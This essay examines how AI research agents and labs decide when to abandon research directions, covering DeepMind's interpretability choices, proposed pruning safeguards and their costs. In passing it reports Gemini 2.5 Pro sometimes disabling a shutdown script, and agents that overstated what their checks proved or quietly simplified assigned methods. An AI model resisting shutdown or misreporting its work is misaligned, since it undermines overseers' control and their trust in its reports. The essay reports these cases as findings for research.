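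The team reduced its work on autoencoders but kept them as a tool. It said it might resume the research if someone made progress on autoencoders' main flaws or had a particularly important and tractable idea. It also acknowledged that fundamental flaws are very hard to distinguish from fixable ones.

Critics questioned the choice of task. The task was to detect harmful intent, a concept that people had defined and labelled, and a linear probe is designed to find labelled concepts. If the model used a slightly different concept, an autoencoder could identify that concept correctly and still lose the comparison. Smith and colleagues themselves became unsure whether even a perfect autoencoder should win. In a reply to them, the researcher Sam Marks argued that interpretability is most valuable where nobody has data that isolates the kind of thinking they want to detect.

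Later evidence is mixed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known and found that they recovered only 9% of those features. But *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts the steering result that DeepMind had cited. With a better way of selecting and labelling latents, autoencoders came close to the benchmark's reference result from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes relatively little compute. The earlier result was therefore at least partly due to poor implementation. However, the improved method relies on supervision, so it loses some of the appeal of autoencoders, which were supposed to find concepts without it.

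In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues convincingly reconcile the evidence by arguing that autoencoders may be weak tools for acting on concepts researchers already know about, but are powerful for discovering new ones. Nanda and colleagues had seen much the same pattern. Autoencoders helped researchers discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, but didn't beat a method based on a single pair of prompts at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

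DeepMind's decision therefore looks reasonable for detection and steering, and less clearly right for discovery. An automated rule that used only the harmful-intent score would have ended work on all three. A mistake would also have done limited harm, because other groups could continue the work. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the team behind the parallel study, describes it as reasonable to keep working on a more ambitious form of autoencoder if researchers have a promising idea.

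### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

By December 2025 the DeepMind team had applied the same reasoning to interpretability in general. Nanda and colleagues announced that they had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks, and recommended a "pragmatic" approach that measures progress on practical tasks. In exploratory work, they aim to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, and to drop it if they see no promising results. A researcher may extend the deadline once.

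Their post describes a project, supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, that this rule might have stopped. It began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a pattern in the activations that seemed to represent the character, which suggested ways to make models harder to jailbreak. Nanda and colleagues accept that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started with a practical task. They attribute its success partly to the team's research taste and early access to new models, advantages they don't expect most researchers to have.

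Four days later, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Gao argues that future AI systems will probably look very different from current ones, so researchers need knowledge that will still apply to them. Someone who understands why a safety method works also has a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

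Gao agrees that researchers need feedback, but says the strictest measures of understanding score every existing technique at exactly zero. A plateau rule that used one of these measures would drop the whole direction at the first check.

There has been progress on weaker measures. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour in a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had at least 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team trained its models to have simple circuits, so the comparison with a circuit from an ordinary model is not quite fair.

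Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answered the pragmatists with the story of Galileo. Merchants and senators valued telescopes for spotting distant ships, but Galileo pointed one at the sky, where it had no practical use, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo was already working on the great scientific questions of his time, and Bau agreed and revised the post. The story is better evidence for curiosity guided by an important question than for aimless exploration.

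*the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that if interpretability research must beat simpler methods on practical tasks, the work that survives will be whatever does well on those tasks, whether or not it helps anyone understand a model. This objection is close to the argument about scores.

The two sides mainly disagree about how many people should do ambitious work. Nanda and colleagues call it one bet among several and say that some fraction of the field should ideally pursue basic science. Their advice is for the next researcher deciding what to do. But if every team adopted the same two-week rule, almost no one might do slow work, which neither side recommends.

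### The case for hard pruning

Slow research may not pay off before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Nanda and colleagues see enough chance of AGI within two to five years that they especially value work that would be useful by then.

Suppose a slow direction needs eight years and has a 30% chance of success, while a fast one needs two years and has a 20% chance. If there is a 40% chance of having at least eight years and a 90% chance of having at least two, the slow direction has a 12% chance of succeeding in time and the fast one has an 18% chance. If both successes would be equally valuable, the fast direction is the better choice, even though the slow one is more likely to work given enough time.

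But if agents could do the slow direction's eight years of work in two, its chance of succeeding in time would rise to 27%. Short timelines are therefore a strong argument against slow work only if AI can't speed it up much. AI may not speed up conceptual research much, since it is hard to train agents for work that nobody can score. It is more likely to speed up ambitious interpretability, where Gao's team has some measures that agents could try to improve.

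Some research agendas have already had a fair trial. Nanda and colleagues say that years of work on ambitious interpretability, by their own team and others, produced less progress than they had hoped. They see no sign that the approximation errors in methods like sparse autoencoders will go away. This is much better evidence for dropping an agenda than an agent gets from an afternoon of failed experiments. Giving every disappointing agenda a few more years would leave little time or money for new ones.

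People who leave a direction can do useful work elsewhere, as the earlier opportunity cost calculations assume. When DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, the researchers began by reading the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. Once the researchers made clear in the instructions that the shutdown came first, the model always complied. A team committed to complex interpretability methods might have taken much longer to find this.

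AI agents may make it easier to reverse pruning mistakes. A team that dropped autoencoders in 2025 could have agents repeat the main tests whenever a new design appears. This works best where a reliable score exists, but a plateau rule is also least likely to be wrong there. Agents could resume work on a conceptual direction just as easily, but someone would still have to judge whether they had made progress.

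## How can a pruning rule be designed to make fewer wrong cuts?

No rule can avoid wrong cuts altogether, because even an ideal searcher drops some good directions. A designer can still make wrong cuts rarer and easier to reverse. Each safeguard has a drawback, usually that it takes work away from the leading direction. Several are still only proposals.

### Setting the test in advance

Before testing starts, a designer can set the smallest gain worth having, the number of runs, and the result that counts as failure, and allow the system to drop a direction only if it fails that test. Otherwise, an agent can stop after three runs because the results look bad, or continue because they look almost good. The main drawback is the extra runs. In the earlier example of noisy scores, reducing the chance of error from 27% to 5% took 22 runs of each direction instead of three.

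*DAGLoop* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that writes down, before each experiment, what a design choice should achieve, what the choice depends on, what to measure and what result counts as a pass.

DAGLoop also chooses what to compare each change with, which helps when changes only work together. Suppose one change gives a model a new way to represent its data, and a second trains the model to use that representation. If the first doesn't raise the score alone, a keep-or-revert loop that tries them separately would reject both, because the second can't work without the first. DAGLoop tests the first change by checking that the representation has the property the second one needs. It then compares the model with both changes to the model with only the first.

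On 36 tasks, DAGLoop averaged 0.646, compared with 0.583 for a standard agent using the same language model. It won 19 tasks, lost ten and tied seven. Two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues tested only the whole system, so it isn't clear how much setting the criteria in advance contributed.

Researchers often fail to report their stopping rules. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* looked at 96 literature reviews in which software excluded studies that no person had checked, and 57 didn't state when the software was allowed to do so. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes that researchers who study AI agents' behaviour register their plans before collecting data. A designer could register a pruning rule in the same way.

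### Finding out what failed

A failed test is a reason to drop an idea only if the idea caused the failure. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI agents, describes an agent that ran out of memory and concluded that its method didn't scale. The code was building a large matrix it didn't need. Once that was fixed, the method did significantly better than the baseline.

Some failures are harder to notice than a crash. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes "implementation drift", in which an agent that runs into difficulty simplifies an idea until the code works. In one case, an agent had to combine two existing methods for planning with a learned model of the world. Training hit a time limit after only 1% of its steps, and the agent began rewriting the program to use something simpler. A bad score for the simpler version would have been little evidence against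 the original idea.

Drug companies have the same problem. In *Can the flow of medicines be improved?*, Morgan, Van Der Graaf and colleagues (2012) analysed decisions about 44 Pfizer programmes in Phase II, the stage that usually gives the first real evidence of whether a drug works in patients. In 43% of cases, they couldn't tell whether the programme had adequately tested the drug's mechanism. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* recommends checking that enough of the drug reaches its target, binds to it and changes the target's activity. An AI agent could make similar checks, such as confirming that the training labels match the examples and that training changed the model as intended.

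Diagnosis takes time and repeat runs, and it can make an agent too forgiving. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) tested agents on visual puzzles that they had to solve by operating a computer through its screen. In 24 summaries of failed attempts, the agents always blamed execution or missing observations, such as a click that hadn't registered. None noticed that they had run out of free holes, which made the puzzle impossible to finish, and 15 of the summaries recommended resuming the same plan. A designer should therefore limit how many repairs a direction can have before a failure counts against it.

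### Keeping agents apart

Starting agents on different directions helped in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but in Chen and colleagues' experiment the variety disappeared within about 20 methods. A designer may therefore also need to control how long agents stay on their starting directions.

Naming a direction in an agent's instructions doesn't ensure that the agent will try it. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed one agent for ten weeks as it ran about 100 experiments on the design of an image-recognition network. On its own initiative, the agent never tried several of the directions in its brief, and it mostly proposed variations on its latest success. After a bold idea failed, it made only safe proposals for several experiments, although the rules allowed another bold one.

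Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the caution after that failure to the agent itself, but they blame their keep-or-revert rule for most of the agent's general preference for small changes. They propose letting an agent keep a few rival designs going, each with its own share of the experiments, and comparing them only after a fixed number of attempts. They haven't tested this. It would slow progress on the best design at first, because the others would get some of its experiments.

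### Letting someone else decide

Agents often judge their own work leniently. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 64 submissions by nine agents on open scientific problems. The agents accepted limited checks as proof that they had met a requirement, and they sometimes reported a shortfall instead of fixing it. An outside judge can send such work back, as in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, though the evidence in that paper comes mainly from one run.

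There is stronger evidence that outside control can stop agents from persisting too long. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions to answer and a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. The agents recognised a failing tool's results as useless at least 97% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered the question at most 7% of the time.

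Writing a stopping rule into the instructions had little effect, but enforcing it in software raised every model's success with a failing tool. After five useless results, the software around the agent removed every option except answering. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 114 of 284 questions correctly when forced to stop this way, but it answered only one of them when it could choose when to stop.

The agents' own judgements triggered this rule, so a designer may need only software that acts on those judgements, not a better judge. But finding a fact is much simpler than research, where five bad results may be due to chance. An outside judge costs little to run, though one built on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes.

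### Suspending a direction instead of deleting it

A system that suspends a direction keeps its code, its results, and a record of why work stopped and what should restart it. Wang (2026) tested a version of such records in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*. After each failed attempt, a separate agent reads the code and output and fills in a short form with fixed options. The agent records whether the code, the method, the hypothesis or the measurement failed, and whether the failure applies only to this attempt, to certain conditions or in general. It also records how strong the evidence is and whether to retry, change the method, narrow the claim or abandon the route. The next agent must accept or reject each record and give a reason.

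On 38 scientific coding tasks, an agent solved 12 on the first attempt, and a fresh agent without a record of earlier failures also solved 12. With a record of one failure, a fresh agent solved 14. An agent given a record summarising three failures solved 18, compared with 17 for an agent that saw the raw output from earlier failures, but producing and using the summary took nearly twice as many tokens overall. These differences are too small to prove much.

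Wang also tested agents on three wave simulation problems. The agents solved none without records, one with records of successes only, and all three with records of failures only. But for at least one problem, the failure records included a setting that had worked with the same starting conditions, so the agent was given part of the answer.

Records are not much use if the cause of a failure is missing or wrong. In *LongPuzzleBench*, 79% of retries ended in exactly the same dead end, and agents that could see their full history did no better at avoiding it. Agents also have to find the relevant record. Wen and colleagues saw better results during development when each agent had its own copy of all the findings than when it had to search a database by keyword.

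A bad record can also spread a mistake. *EvoScientist* (2026) describes a system of research agents in which a model is prompted to read one proposal and the report of its experiments, then decide whether to record a failed direction. If the experiments had an unnoticed bug, every later agent could inherit the wrong conclusion.

The system can correct such records with a reopening trigger, which is a specific change that makes a suspended direction worth testing again. Safdar and Saadeldin propose labelling each accepted finding with the model size, data and training length used to test it, and rechecking the most important findings when any of these change. The same labels would be useful for rejected ideas. Yang and colleagues' Zetema design can restore archived branches. Neither group tested whether reopening recovers good directions.

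| Reason for suspending the direction | Possible trigger |
|---|---|
| The model almost never succeeded at a necessary step | A new model succeeds at that step in 5% of attempts |
| No test could detect progress | A new test finds most of the faults that researchers plant |
| Each experiment cost too much | The cost falls by half |
| The failure had no clear cause | A new tool can inspect the part that failed |
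| A proof ruled the approach out | Someone finds an error in the proof or a way around its assumptions |

If Pfizer had suspended its GLP-1 programme around 1990 with a plan to resume it once someone found a version that lasts for hours in the blood, the discovery of the Gila monster peptide would have met that condition within a few years.

Vague triggers can lead to a lot of retesting. If "a better model" reopened all of 200 suspended directions, a ten-hour test of each would take 2,000 hours after every release. Testing only the step that failed might take a few minutes per direction.

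### Reserving part of the budget

Triggers don't protect a direction that looks worse than its rivals for no identifiable reason. To protect such a direction, a designer can set aside a fixed share of the budget that the leading direction can't use. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest that each time an agent has run a set number of experiments, it should have to try a new mechanism, however low it estimates the chance of success. Yang and colleagues would also reserve resources for uncertain ideas, but would limit how much those ideas can use. Both are proposals, with some support from bandit theory, where good strategies for problems with no fixed end keep returning to options that look poor.

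Holding back part of the leading direction's budget as a reserve usually reduces its progress by a smaller percentage than the budget cut, because its last hours tend to be its least productive. If progress grows with the square root of effort, taking 20% of the budget reduces progress by about 11%, compared with 20% if progress is proportional to effort.

The system should use its reserve for a few fair tests rather than many small ones. If a fair test takes 250 hours, a reserve of 1,000 hours is enough for four. Dividing it among 20 tests would leave 50 hours for each, too few to justify a conclusion. The system should choose directions for the reserve by how much they would be worth if they worked, or by lottery, since ranking them by current score would repeat the original rule.

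### Auditing a random sample

A designer can estimate how often a rule makes wrong cuts by reopening a random sample of the directions it dropped. No published study appears to have done this for AI research agents, but people who review scientific literature have a similar method.

In a systematic review, reviewers try to find every relevant study on a question. Software ranks the documents by likely relevance, and the reviewers read down the list until they decide to stop. Some use a patience rule, stopping after a set number of irrelevant documents in a row. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, show that this is unreliable, partly because it ignores how many documents remain. Under their rule, reviewers draw a random sample from the unread documents and stop only if the sample makes it unlikely that they have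 missed more than a chosen share of the relevant ones. In simulations with a target of finding 95% of relevant documents, this random-sampling rule stopped too early about 5% of the time, as intended. On data from real reviews, the paper's full method saved an average of 17% of the reading.

Suppose a pruning rule has dropped 200 directions, and an audit reopens 20 at random. If two succeed, the rule wrongly dropped an estimated 10%, or 20 directions. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%, so the true number could be from about three to more than 60.

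| Directions reopened | Directions that pay off | Estimated share wrongly dropped | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 17% |
| 20 | 2 | 10% | 1% to 32% |
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 3% to 22% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 5% to 18% |
| 200 | 20 | 10% | 6% to 15% |

These intervals assume a very large pool of dropped directions. If 20 of 200 are reopened, the correct interval is slightly narrower, and reopening all 200 would leave no sampling error.

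A designer can detect a terrible rule by auditing 20 dropped directions, but fine-tuning a decent rule takes many more. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a rule that wrongly drops 5% of directions from one that wrongly drops 10%, the designer would need to reopen about 435 directions under each.

The percentage of cuts that were wrong can also make a rule look better than it is. If a rule made 200 cuts and 20 of them dropped good directions, only 10% of its cuts were wrong. But if the search kept only five good directions, it lost 80% of the good ones.

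Reading a document usually shows whether it is relevant, but reopening a direction is a less conclusive test of whether it was worth pursuing. If the test has a 5% false positive rate, about one in 20 worthless directions will appear to succeed, so each apparent success needs a second test. If the test is too small, it will miss good directions, and the estimate of wrong cuts will be too low. The audit must also compare what a reopened direction achieves with what the same effort achieves elsewhere, because dropping the direction was a mistake only if it achieves more.

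### What the safeguards cost together

Suppose an alignment programme has a budget of 10,000 processor-hours to look for hidden goals in language models. Nine of its ten research directions have a score, and the tenth is conceptual work on what should count as a hidden goal. Each scored run takes five hours.

Without safeguards, the programme runs each scored direction and a baseline three times, which takes 150 hours. It then spends the remaining 9,850 hours on the leading direction. With safeguards, six of the nine scored directions fail a larger test, leaving the leading direction and two others.

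| Safeguard | What the programme does | Hours taken from the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Larger test | Runs each scored direction and the baseline 22 times | 950 |
| Diagnosis | Spends 50 hours checking each of the six failures | 300 |
| Separate directions | Keeps agents on two runners-up for 400 hours each | 800 |
| Outside judge | Reviews the six cuts and sends one back for more work | 150 |
| Records and triggers | Records the failures and retests one direction on a new model | 200 |
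| Reserve | Gives 500 hours each to the conceptual work and one failed direction | 1,000 |
| Random audit | Reopens one of the six dropped directions, chosen by lottery | 300 |
| Total | | 3,700 |

The leader is left with 6,150 hours, or 38% less. If its progress grows with the square root of effort, it makes about 21% less progress. Suppose the safeguards might uncover a direction worth three times what the leader would have achieved with its full budget. The safeguards would break even if the chance of finding that direction were about 10%, or about 16% if the leader's progress is proportional to effort.

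Diagnosis, the judge and the records together take less than 7% of the leader's hours, so they are easier to justify than the rest. The conceptual direction has no score and can't be put through the larger test, so it depends on the reserve. The audit is too small to be informative for one programme, since it would take twenty programmes like this one to produce a sample of 20.

### Does structure make capable agents worse?

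One objection to these safeguards is that capable agents may work better without prescribed structure. During development, Wen and colleagues found that a fixed sequence of planning, coding, testing and analysis produced worse results than no set workflow. The sequence led agents into full experiments, while agents without it first ran small tests of the assumptions behind an idea. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) offers similar evidence. Its highest success rate on research tasks, 68.3%, came from a strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, running in very simple agent software.

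Other evidence favours structure. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three kinds of agent software on everyday assistant tasks, and wrongly predicted beforehand that the software would matter less for stronger models. On the harder tasks, the choice of software changed Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points, and the more structured versions did better. Including the runs excluded because of a technical fault halves that difference. The simplest version also had somewhat different tools, and models from other companies didn't benefit from the multi-agent version as Anthropic's did.

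Strong models may need less help, but the kind of help still matters. DAGLoop's advantage was about half as large when its language model could reason at full length as when it couldn't. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) likewise finds that added structure corrects less in a stronger model and can disrupt what the model already does well. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) notes that detailed guidance can raise performance while reducing autonomy, because the agent carries out a method instead of discovering one.

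Most of the safeguards limit when an agent may close a direction and how much of the budget the leading direction can take, but don't tell the agent how to do research. The objection that safeguards constrain the agent therefore applies most strongly to detailed experimental plans like DAGLoop's, and much less to a reserve, a record or an audit. Even without safeguards, a keep-or-revert rule constrains an agent.

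### When safeguards become over-persistence

Several safeguards together can keep a hopeless direction alive. If five safeguards each have an independent 20% chance of giving a hopeless direction another round of work, 67% of such directions will get at least one more round. Each extension may look reasonable, as each new CETP inhibitor did.

Extra time doesn't necessarily improve an agent's judgement. When Zhang and colleagues told small models how many actions they had, the models tended to wait until the last one to answer. Doubling the limit roughly doubled their use of the failing tool without making them more successful. The agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues also failed to abandon weak projects, even after repeated bad reviews and with plenty of money left.

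A designer can set a single limit on the extensions a direction receives from all safeguards combined. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers similarly allow one extension to a two-week deadline. Lakatos's distinction between discoveries and excuses applies here too, so anyone requesting more time should predict a new result that the next round could fail to produce. If that result doesn't appear, the direction should go back into suspension until a trigger reopens it. The limit will cause some wrong cuts, so the random audit should include directions that reached it.
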